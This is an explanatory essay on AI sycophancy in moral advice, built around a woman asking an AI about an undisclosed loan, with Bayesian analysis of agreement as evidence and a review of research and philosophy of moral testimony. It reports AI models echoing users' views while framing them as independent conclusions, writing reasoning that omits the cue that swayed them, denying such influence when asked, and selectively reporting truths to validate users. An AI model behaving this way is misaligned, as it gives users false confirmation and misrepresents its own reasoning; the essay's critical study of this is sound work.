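# When an AI presents a user's moral view as its own conclusion

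## What it means for an AI to return a user's moral view as its own

When people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude personal or factual questions, they often include their own opinions. Since about 2022, researchers have documented that the answers tend to move toward those opinions. They call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. With a moral question, the user usually has no answer key to check the reply against. If the reply also reads as though the AI reached its conclusion independently, the user may mistake their own opinion for a second, independent one.

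Suppose a woman borrowed 20,000 dollars from her mother, who has since died. The will divides the estate equally between the woman and her brother and does not mention the loan, which he has never heard of. She describes all this to an AI, says she sees nothing wrong with not telling him, and asks what it thinks. The debt may have legal consequences, but she is asking what is right. Here are three invented replies she might get.

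- A reply that defers openly: "You see nothing wrong in it, and you knew your mother far better than I could. Going by your view, I would leave it there."
- A reply that agrees as if from its own reasoning: "Having thought this through, I don't believe you owe your brother the information. The loan was between you and your mother, and raising it now would hurt him for little gain."
- A reply that disagrees: "I think you should tell him. If the loan was still owed, half of it would be his, and he can't let it go if he doesn't know about it."

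Suppose the same AI, given the same facts but not her opinion, would answer that she should tell her brother. This is its neutral verdict, the one it gives on a case when the user states no view. Both agreeing replies differ from the neutral verdict because of what she said. In the openly deferring reply, the AI tells her this. The other reply has independent framing, meaning that its wording presents the verdict as the AI's own conclusion and leaves out the influence of the user's view.

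### Three conditions

An AI returns a user's moral view as its own when all of the following hold:

1. The user has stated a view on the moral question, before or while asking for the AI's judgement.
2. The reply agrees with that view, and the verdict would have been different if the user had not stated it.
3. The reply does not say that the user's view influenced the verdict.

The openly deferring reply fails the third condition. The woman learns nothing new from it, but she knows that. The reply that tells her to speak to her brother fails the second condition.

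Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a similar rule for sycophancy in general. They require a cue from the user, a response that shifts toward the cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises and independence. To apply the last requirement, an assessor must decide whether the answer got worse, which is hard for a moral question on which thoughtful people differ. The third condition above avoids this difficulty because an assessor only has to compare verdicts and read what the reply says about its grounds. As a result, the conditions also include cases where the user's view moved the AI toward a better answer. That seems right here, because the user is mistaken about where the agreement came from, and she can make that mistake even when the conclusion is sound.

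None of the conditions includes a motive. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that "sycophantic" is the wrong word for language models because a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, and a model has no advantage to seek. They would call the models "complacent" instead. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) keep the word "sycophancy" for a pattern in outputs and assume no intent behind it.

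### Why one conversation cannot show the second condition

The second condition concerns what the AI would have concluded if the woman had not given her opinion. An AI that would have favoured silence anyway could send her exactly the same words, including "having thought this through", so she could not tell from the reply whether her opinion had changed the verdict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, make the related point that personal questions lack a ground truth, so users and developers struggle to assess a single exchange.

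Finding out requires comparing a model's answers with and without the user's view. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same moral choice, such as which of two groups of people to save from death, in three versions. One prompt contained only the choice, another added a cue such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, and the third named the other group instead. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. To measure this variation, the researchers ran the cue-free prompts a second time. Choice rates changed by only 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points between runs, compared with average shifts of 12 to 18 points across the seven kinds of cue. Some shifts went against the cue, which is why the second condition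 requires agreement as well as change.

Because of this randomness, the neutral verdict is strictly a rate. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the AI approves of silence in 10 runs out of 100 when the woman gives no opinion, and in 70 out of 100 when she does. Then at least 60 of the 70 approving replies depended on her opinion, and up to 10 would have come anyway. Someone who had made all 200 runs still could not tell whether the approving reply she received was her own view coming back, but they could say that the chance was at least six in seven.

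Asking the AI does not settle the question either. After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and whether it had worked. In 78% of the trials where the choice had shifted significantly against the cue, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. Models differed, though, and DeepSeek mostly admitted the effect in its few such trials on the life-saving task. The 78% figure also does not cover choices that moved with the cue, which is the woman's case. Still, a denial from the AI should not reassure her much.

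### Agreement, advocacy and comfort

Much agreement is harmless. If the AI already favoured silence when asked neutrally, its agreement is honest, even if it pleases her. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

New facts also differ from a view. If the woman mentions a letter in which her mother forgave the loan, the verdict should change, so a fair neutral verdict is based on her account with the letter included and only her opinion removed. Facts and opinion are not always easy to separate, because people describe their own conflicts selectively. The three conditions do not catch cases where a story that favors her may produce a verdict that favors her, even without her stated opinion.

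An AI that argues a side on request is also not presenting the user's moral view as its own. If she asks for the best case for saying nothing and the AI supplies it, she knows it was arguing the side she requested. This applies only when she realizes she is asking for one side, and Germani and Spitale contend that many users do not notice that their prompt already contains the conclusion they prefer.

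Researchers disagree most about comfort. A reply such as "That is a lot to carry so soon after a funeral" offers sympathy without a verdict. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. This partly overlaps with the three conditions. In one of their examples, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that the user did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's stated view but tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues also note that offering practical suggestions without comment can act as tacit approval. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, who were split on whether softening the tone or avoiding criticism counts as sycophancy.

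A warm tone is weak evidence that an AI has adopted the user's verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took replies that told posters they were in the wrong from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. A language model rewrote the replies to acknowledge the poster's side more. Although 97.9% of the rewrites kept the verdict, they scored much higher than the originals on standard measures of social sycophancy. Isley and colleagues conclude that an AI can engage warmly with a user and still hold to its own judgement, which they call receptive independence. In the loan case, a reply like this would be kind but still tell her to speak to her brother.

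### How a model writes a verdict and its reasons

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, draws one, adds it and repeats. The text so far includes the woman's opinion, so her opinion can influence every word of both the verdict and the reasons. Even if the model writes the reasons first, they follow her opinion, and if it writes them second, they follow the verdict as well. The model never writes down a separate judgement that she could ask to see.

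Many models now write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning text, before they answer. This text can look like a record of how the model reached its verdict, and sometimes it may be one. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that changed the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an early demonstration in which text hinting at a particular answer shifted models' outputs, but their reasoning never mentioned the hint. In the loan case, every sentence about privacy between mother and daughter could be defensible, and the explanation would still be unfaithful if the woman's opinion had decided which argument the model wrote.

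One test of faithfulness, from Lanham and colleagues, interferes with a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, they take the reasoning to have been produced after the fact, as *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) explains. Even if the model passed this test, the woman's opinion might still have shaped the reasoning that led to the verdict.

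The chain of thought is also unlikely to contain a neutral verdict that the model abandons only in its final answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) labelled the reasoning and the answers of models that handle images as well as text, and nearly always either both deferred to the user or neither did. The average gap between them was 1.39% in single exchanges and 0.77% under repeated pressure. There is also no settled way to decide whether a given chain is faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Young in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about what the user believed, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance.

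### Why training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for an AI's tendency to agree with the user is training on human approval. Developers show people pairs of replies and ask which they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices as a score, and then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 such pairs by 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the preferred reply, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. Training can amplify a small preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that light training changes the rate of agreement by roughly β × p(1 − p) × (the average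 score of agreeing replies minus the average score of the others), where β is the strength of the training and p is the share of replies that agreed beforehand. Agreement therefore rises whenever agreeing replies score higher on average. The effect is largest where the model previously agreed about half the time, and it nearly vanishes where the model almost always or almost never agreed. Their analysis concerns false beliefs, but such an even split seems likely on contested moral questions.

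Newer evidence complicates this account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one in three collections of human choices. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For moral and interpersonal claims that their grader judged invalid, the difference was 23.4 points in votes from users of the Chatbot Arena website and slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values. So whether training on human approval makes a model agree with users' moral views may depend a good deal on whom developers ask and how they ask.

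*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers the rival explanation that models revise their answers using information in the prompt, which is often useful, but give too much weight to a user's unsupported assertions. Models also changed their answers when the prompt attributed the same false claim to someone other than the user. Compared with when the claim came from the user, they did so far more often when the source seemed credible and less often when it was a neutral third party. The user's belief had nearly the same effect when the model's instructions said that only a private grader would see the answer. The study tested only factual questions, so it is unclear whether the findings apply to moral ones. The cause makes little difference to the woman, since under either explanation the verdict follows her opinion and she cannot learn this from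 the reply.

### The two claims

One claim is that the woman ends up surer of her view than she has reason to be. Cheng and colleagues observe that people often seek advice hoping for an outside opinion, and she takes the AI's reply for one. If her own stated view produced the agreement, she has received false independent confirmation, meaning agreement that a user takes for a separate judgement although it came from the user's own view. Whether she is too sure depends on how much an AI's agreement should count as evidence, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats as a problem of biased sampling.

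The other claim, about society, is that when millions of people get moral advice this way, their views harden and moral deliberation weakens. Deliberation here means weighing the reasons for and against a view, including other people's objections, before settling on it. Germani and Spitale put forward versions of both claims. They argue that a belief comes back to the user in a "seemingly reasoned form", that the user does not realise the agreement wasn't an independent assessment, and that this leads to echo chambers in which people are less likely to look for correction. Their argument is mostly about false beliefs, and they base it on concepts and earlier studies, not on measurements of their own.

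The claim about society needs more support than the claim about the single user. The woman may be satisfied with the reply and never ask a friend who would have taken her brother's side. But without an AI, she might not have asked anyone.

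## How much an AI's agreement should count as evidence

Suppose the woman with the loan is 60% sure that it is permissible to stay silent, and the AI then agrees with her. How much this should change her confidence depends on how likely the AI was to agree if she is right compared with if she is wrong. This assumes that her question has a right answer that evidence can bear on, which some philosophers deny for moral questions.

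### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 60% corresponds to odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, multiplies the two:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

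A ratio above 1 raises her confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone.

Two numbers determine the ratio for an AI's agreement: the chance a that the model's own neutral verdict is right, and the share s of cases in which the model copies the user's view instead.

- If her view is right, the AI agrees whenever it copies her (s), and also when it does not copy her and its own verdict is right, which adds (1 − s)a.
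- If her view is wrong, the AI again agrees whenever it copies her (s), and also when it does not copy her and its own verdict is wrong, which adds (1 − s)(1 − a).

Dividing one by the other gives:

likelihood ratio for agreement = (s + (1 − s)a) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − a))

This example uses a = 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the model never copies, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so her odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 86%. If it copies half the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and she should move to about 69%. If it always copies, the ratio is 1, and she should stay at 60%.

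She cannot determine s from the reply. A reply framed as an independent conclusion encourages her to use the ratio of 4, while one that openly defers to her shows that the ratio is 1. If the model always copies her view, the two replies have the same value as evidence, and the difference between 60% and 86% comes entirely from the wording.

In the loan case, with its invented rates, her opinion raised approval of silence from 10% of runs to 70%. A model that copied her in two thirds of runs would produce that change, because 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.7, which gives a rough idea of s. If the loan case were typical, a reply agreeing with her would have a ratio of about 1.27 and would raise her confidence to 66%. Learning the neutral verdict would help her far more, and in this case it usually goes against her.

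The formula rests on several assumptions. One is that there are only two possible verdicts, so any two mistaken people must agree with each other. With more options, such as telling her brother but asking him to waive his share, mistakes would coincide less often and agreement would count for more. Another is that the model copies wrong views as often as right ones. A third is that the model's own errors are unrelated to hers, which is easy to doubt because the model learned from text by people who share many of her habits of thought. If its own verdict is right 80% of the time when she is right but only 60% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is 2 even for a model that never copies.

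### Disagreement and repeated agreement

If the AI tells her to speak to her brother, it disagrees with her, so she knows that it did not copy her view and that the reply reflects the model's own judgment. The chance of disagreement is (1 − s)(1 − a) if she is right and (1 − s)a if she is wrong. The ratio of the two is (1 − a)/a, because the factor (1 − s) cancels. With a = 0.8, this ratio is 1/4 for every s below 1, and her confidence should fall from 60% to about 27%.

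| Share of cases copied (s) | Ratio for agreement | 60% becomes, after agreement | 60% becomes, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 62% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | does not occur |

A user who knows s is not misled on average. With s at 0.5, she should expect agreement 78% of the time, and the frequent small rises in her confidence balance the rare large falls. However, Blandfort and colleagues found that models sometimes move away from a stated preference. Such a model can also disagree because of her opinion, so its disagreement is weaker evidence.

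Repetition makes a mistake about s much worse. Suppose she rewords her question twice and the AI agrees all three times. If she treats the replies as three independent judgements, her odds become 1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 96 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. If the model only copied her, her confidence should still be 60%.

Three replies from one model may not amount to three judgements, even if none was copied from another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who all tell the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Once one of them says a chicken is male, a listener should be 90% confident, and hearing the others agree should not change that. This holds even if the people have never met or influenced each other. A model that answers the same question several times is probably close to this case, and several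 models trained on much the same text are probably close to it too, though to a lesser degree.

A careful user would also learn about the AI from its replies. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to always copy her view or never copy it. One agreement then has a ratio of 1.5. Three agreements together have the same ratio, since (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.756/0.504 = 1.5. This calculation generously assumes that uncopied verdicts are independent of one another. Each agreement supports her view, but it also makes it more likely that the AI always copies. From the third agreement on, the second effect is larger, so the ratio falls. After three agreements, she is 69% confident in her view, while the trusting user was 99% confident.

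### When a dependent opinion still counts

Philosophers worked on this problem for human advisers well before chatbots. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson should use the number of experts on each side of a dispute. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are just as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a thousand of them give a listener no more reason to accept a claim than the guru alone.

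Goldman's proof uses the likelihood ratio. When a guru and a follower both believe a claim, the ratio for the pair equals the guru's own ratio multiplied by a second fraction. That fraction is the chance that the follower believes the claim, given that the guru does and the claim is true, divided by the same chance when the claim is false. For a blind follower both chances are 1, so the follower's belief leaves the ratio unchanged. Someone who follows the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if they follow him just as often when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

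In the loan case, the woman corresponds to the guru and the AI to the follower, and she is also the listener who counts the opinions. The formula for agreement is therefore Goldman's second fraction. It equals 1 when the model always copies her view, or when a is 0.5, meaning the model's own verdict is no better than a coin toss.

A model's replies vary from run to run, which a user might take as a sign that the model is judging for itself. Barnett gives an example of why this would be a mistake. A student rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless the die shows a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict with certainty that the two answers will agree, but when they do, an onlooker learns only that the die did not show a six.

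In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) objects that the principle behind Goldman's conclusion is not true in general and that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain Coady's reasoning with a weather forecast in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may know little about weather but still be good judges of forecasters. If they are, their agreement is some evidence that the forecaster is worth believing, even if they repeat everything he predicts.

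The other objection is a 2013 argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, which Barnett sets out. She separates blind reliance from what she calls autonomous reliance, in which a person assesses how reliable the source is, watches for signs of error and compares the claim with what they already believe. A student who checks a neighbour's answer before copying it adds support for it, because he might have noticed a mistake.

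Goldman himself accepts that checking can make agreement count as evidence, which narrows the dispute. A second person may start from the first person's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. That person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false, so their agreement is evidence for it. Barnett defends a version of the principle that fits these cases, on which an agreeing opinion adds nothing if a listener could have been certain of it in advance.

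Barnett gives the example of two students who are each right five times out of six. If they work independently and agree, confidence in their answer rises from about 83% to about 96%. If the second always copies the first, it stays at about 83%. Barnett also describes a copier who has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If that student never spoils a right answer, the same arithmetic gives 10/11, or about 91%. When a follower vets the source, Barnett says the favourable assessment is the evidence. Someone who already knows about the assessment gains no further evidence from the agreement.

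Coady's objection would make the AI's agreement count as evidence only if the AI were a good judge of whether this woman is reliable on moral questions. If it knows her only from a few paragraphs about her mother's will, it has very little to go on. Lackey's objection is more promising, because a model might go along with most stated views but still resist those that are clearly wrong. Suppose it copies right views 70% of the time and wrong views 30% of the time. With a = 0.8, the ratio for agreement is 0.94/0.44, or about 2.1, and her confidence should rise from 60% to 76%. If the two rates are swapped, the ratio is about 1.1 and her confidence should rise only to 63%. The swapped case could plausibly arise if models give way to insistent users and people insist most when their case is weak.

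So to judge how much an agreement should count as evidence, she would need to know both the overall rate of copying and whether the model copies wrong views less often than right ones. Researchers can measure that difference only on questions where they know which views are wrong.

The reply also contains reasons, which she can judge for herself. A consideration she had missed may properly influence her even if the AI simply copied her verdict. When one person comes to agree because of another's argument, Barnett suggests asking how likely the argument was to persuade if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. Similar questions apply to an AI that argues for her view. A fluent model can write a plausible case for silence whether or not silence is right, so the fact that it wrote one should count for little, whatever she thinks of the particular points.

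### Examples that fit the user's hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models a chatbot that supplies examples instead of a verdict. A user trying to work out a pattern has several hypotheses. She picks one at random, with probability proportional to her confidence in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores her hypothesis and draws its next example from the real pattern, while a sycophantic one draws it from the pattern her hypothesis describes. Either way, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as though the example came from the real pattern.

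When a user sees unbiased examples, her belief converges on the hypothesis that best predicts them, which is the true one if it is among those she considers. The average belief across many such users does not change if the examples are sycophantic.

An invented case shows why. She gives hypothesis A a 60% chance and hypothesis B 40%, and a certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is. She names A with probability 0.6, so she sees this example with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If she sees it, her confidence in A rises to 86%. If she doesn't, it falls to 27%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, her average confidence is still exactly 60%. The general proof works the same way: the sycophantic chatbot produces each example as often as she expected to see it, so the rises and falls cancel. With the unbiased chatbot, the average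 would be 74% if A is true and 39% if B is. With the sycophantic one, it is 60% in both cases, because the truth has no effect on what she sees.

Individual users' beliefs do not stay at the average. If the chatbot keeps drawing examples from the hypothesis that a user first named, her belief concentrates on that hypothesis, whether it is right or wrong. This happens even if she is unbiased and careful, and her only error is about where the examples come from.

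The researchers tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online. Each person tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, in a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but the sequence suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied every sequence after the first, and it had different instructions for each of five groups. The discovery rates include only the 504 people who gave a final guess.

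| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | from a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | to contradict the guess while obeying the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | no instruction, but told to validate the user enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | to fit both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
| Default | no instruction beyond running the task | 5.9% |

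The gap of 23.6 percentage points between the random and default chatbots is the clearest result. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming sequences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04).

Confidence changed more sharply. From the first round to the third, it rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one, and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with the random one. These comparisons are somewhat less reliable because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group. People may have left because the sequences kept contradicting their guesses.

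The default chatbot's users did no better than the confirming chatbot's, even though nobody had told the default chatbot to flatter anyone. The agreeable chatbot's users found the rule about twice as often as the default chatbot's, although with roughly a hundred people in each group that could be chance. If it isn't, the choice of examples did more harm than the praise. Sequences that ignored the guess also helped about twice as many people as sequences chosen to contradict it, and an adviser who always argues against the user is likewise choosing what to say based on the user's view.

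The task was abstract and had no stakes. The paper leaves open whether the effect would be weaker for deep-seated social and political beliefs, because they are harder to change, or stronger, because developers train models heavily to avoid offence on those topics.

### A chatbot that picks what to report

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a longer conversation about a yes-or-no question. Their example is whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

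1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it chooses whatever report will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if the report is false. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
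4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

The user starts at 50%, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

A naive user assumes every report is honest. She gives each one a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so her confidence in one side passes 99% once it has twelve more reports in its favour than the other. With an honest chatbot, she very rarely becomes that confident in the false side. This happened significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and in half of all conversations at π = 1. At π = 1 the evidence has no influence, and the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first. The half of users who become certain of the truth therefore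 have no better grounds than the half who become certain of the false side.

Falsehood explains only part of this. A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled some users, but less often than the validating one at every π above 0. Chandra and colleagues then restricted the validating chatbot to true reports. The rate fell but was still significantly above the honest baseline from π = 0.1, because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention. Similarly, in the loan case, it may be true that the news would hurt her brother and that the loan was private, but a reply that gave only such points would still mislead her about the balance of reasons.

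They also modelled an informed user, who knows how the chatbot selects its reports but not how often it panders (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and estimates it as the conversation goes on. She went wrong much less often, though still significantly more often than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards her error rate fell, because constant validation is easy to detect. Restricting the chatbot to true reports did not help her, as her error rate then rose with π and was significantly higher than with an honest chatbot from 0.2 upwards. The researchers suspect that selecting true reports is harder to detect than inventing false ones.

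Chandra and colleagues conclude that warning users would reduce the problem without removing it. Correct use of Bayes' rule limits how large the remaining problem can be. A user who starts at 50% and is right about how the chatbot works will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π that she thought possible. The much higher figure of one half applies to naive users, who reason ideally but have one badly false belief about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases can be small, but argue that small rates still matter when a chatbot has a great many users.

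Real users who have heard that chatbots flatter know much less than the model's informed user, who has an exact description of the chatbot's strategy and a hundred rounds to estimate π. The woman may have only a general warning and one reply. Knowing about flattery may not even make people discount it. In studies the researchers cite, some people who noticed it became sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it.

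Neither model is about moral questions. In both, the user is trying to discover a fact from evidence of known strength, whereas the woman has no number like the 3/5 for how strongly her brother's likely hurt counts in favour of silence. The user in both models also states each view as often as her belief in it would suggest, so someone who is 60% sure speaks for the other side four times in ten. A person who asks for moral advice probably states the view she leans towards every time. That changes the result for the average user. In the small example above, someone who always named A would average 74% after one sycophantic example, whether or not A was true.

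## Whether the argument holds for moral questions

The woman can use Bayes' rule to decide how far to change her mind only if her view about the loan can be right or wrong, and only if another judgement of the case is evidence of whether it is right. Both conditions are easier to accept for a medical diagnosis than for a duty to a brother. There may be no moral facts for the AI to confirm, and if there are, perhaps nobody should believe them on someone else's word. The AI also gives reasons, which she can weigh without trusting the AI. Her own opinion may also deserve some weight in its verdict.

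### If there are no moral facts

Some philosophers hold that moral statements do not describe anything. According to emotivism, the simplest version of this view, "it is fine not to tell him" expresses an attitude, as a shrug does. An attitude can't be true, so the AI's agreement can't make it more likely to be true.

Few people who ask for moral advice can accept the position in that form. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate about taking other people's word on moral questions, Hills (2013) points out that doubting moral knowledge is not enough, because one person might still pass on a belief that is true or better justified than the alternatives. A sceptic must also deny moral truth and justification, and someone who denied all three should presumably stop making moral judgements. The woman has made a moral judgement and wants to know whether it is sound.

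More developed theories leave room for her question. The philosopher Allan Gibbard holds that moral judgements express acceptance of norms. But as Sliwa notes in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), he also holds that someone else finding a norm "independently credible" can be a reason to accept it. An endorsement that the woman's own opinion produced is not independent in this way.

The evidential argument can therefore work without moral facts. The claim "silence is permissible" can be replaced with the claim that most careful judges would approve of silence if each knew the facts, considered the case separately and did not know the user's view. This new claim is about people, so it can be true or false whether or not there are moral facts. In the formula, a is now the chance that the AI's neutral verdict matches the majority of those judges, rather than the chance that it is right.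 The rest of the formula stays the same, and agreement from an AI that always copies the user still has a likelihood ratio of 1.

On a contested question there may be no clear majority. She would then do better to estimate what share of such judges would side with her. A rule from the mathematician Laplace covers the simplest case, in which she starts out regarding every share as equally likely:

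estimated share = (number who agree + 1) / (number asked + 2)

If she counts herself as the only judge asked so far, the estimate is 2/3. A second judge who agrees independently raises it to 3/4. A copy of her own opinion should leave it at 2/3, and if she moves to 3/4, she has counted one opinion twice. Even 2/3 is on the high side, because she may be keeping 10,000 dollars by staying silent and is hardly a typical judge of the case.

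This restatement requires someone to say whose judgement counts, because judges who share her family's assumptions about money may converge on a different answer from judges in general. A relativist, for whom moral truth depends on each person's own standards, might ask only what she herself would conclude after careful thought. An AI that copies her view doesn't help there either, because it returns the opinion she started with, and she is trying to find out whether she would still hold it after careful thought.

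The objection succeeds only for someone who thinks no further judgement, including her own later one, has any bearing on a moral view. Such a person has little use for the AI's opinion. Even she would be mistaken if she believed the AI had reached that opinion independently, since how the model produced it is an ordinary matter of fact.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Even if there are moral facts, many philosophers think people should work them out for themselves and not simply accept them from others. Sliwa quotes a case from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she believes a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Nobody would mind if she took the friend's word about train times, but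 many readers find the moral case disturbing.

Philosophers call a moral claim that comes without reasons pure moral testimony. Pessimists think that relying on it is problematic in a way that relying on other testimony is not, and optimists disagree. Hills's pessimism rests on a set of abilities she calls moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of why it is right and give one in her own words. She can also draw the verdict from the reasons and give the reasons for the verdict, both in that case and in similar ones. Being told the answer does not usually produce these abilities. Hills also connects understanding with acting for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right has done the right thing, but in her view his action lacks moral worth.

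Sarah McGrath holds that theories have to explain why moral deference seems odd. In a 2011 passage that Sliwa quotes, she argues that if there were deep and unobvious moral facts, some people would be better placed than others to discover them. Deferring to those people should then seem no stranger than deferring to scientists or geographers. McGrath uses the fact that it does seem stranger to challenge belief in moral facts.

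Sliwa answers that people rely on moral testimony all the time when they take advice. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's family is less wealthy and has offered less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether they may ask Tom's family for more. They consult a friend whose judgement they trust. Even if they know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay, they may still be unsure whether the request is reasonable. They therefore want the friend's moral judgement, not a prediction about feelings, and nobody finds it disturbing that they rely on it.

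When a case does disturb people, Sliwa thinks the cause is something other than testimony. She imagines a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. We are troubled that he needed to ask. Eleanor's question is so controversial that she can't reasonably expect to find a reliable adviser, and other people ask to avoid responsibility for a decision. Hills accepts that such factors explain part of the puzzle but says that whether they explain all of it is still disputed.

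Sliwa's account of why advice helps is the part of her paper most useful for assessing the AI's agreement. Tom and Sara would have to cover any shortfall themselves or cut their plans, so they have an interest in thinking the request is fair. They can't easily correct for this bias on their own, because they don't know how large it is and might overcorrect. The friend can help because she doesn't share that interest. Practice may also make an adviser better at recognising unfairness, just as it makes a doctor better at reading X-rays.

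The woman with the loan is in much the same position as the couple. If an AI's verdict follows her opinion, it reflects her own self-interest, which removes her main reason for asking. Sliwa's defence of moral advice is therefore a reason to object to advice that copies the user's opinion.

In an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, which Hills retells, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising any but the most obvious cases. Jones thinks he should accept the word of the women around him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see their reasons. Suppose Peter asked an AI instead and mentioned that one of the men seemed fine to him. If the AI copied his view, it would repeat the judgement he has most reason to distrust. Hills reports wide agreement that some adults may rely on moral testimony if their own judgement is too biased or flawed; these are also the people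 whom copying harms most.

A strict pessimist might say that the woman should never have given weight to anyone's say-so, so her only mistake was to count the agreement at all, and it makes no difference whether the AI copied her. Lee, Robson and Sinclair give a reason to doubt this in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*. They distinguish using testimony to form a view from using it as a sign of whether someone handled the evidence well in reaching a view she already holds. For example, if a diner calculates her share of a restaurant bill as £17.88 and the nine others all get £17.99, she should become less sure of her arithmetic.

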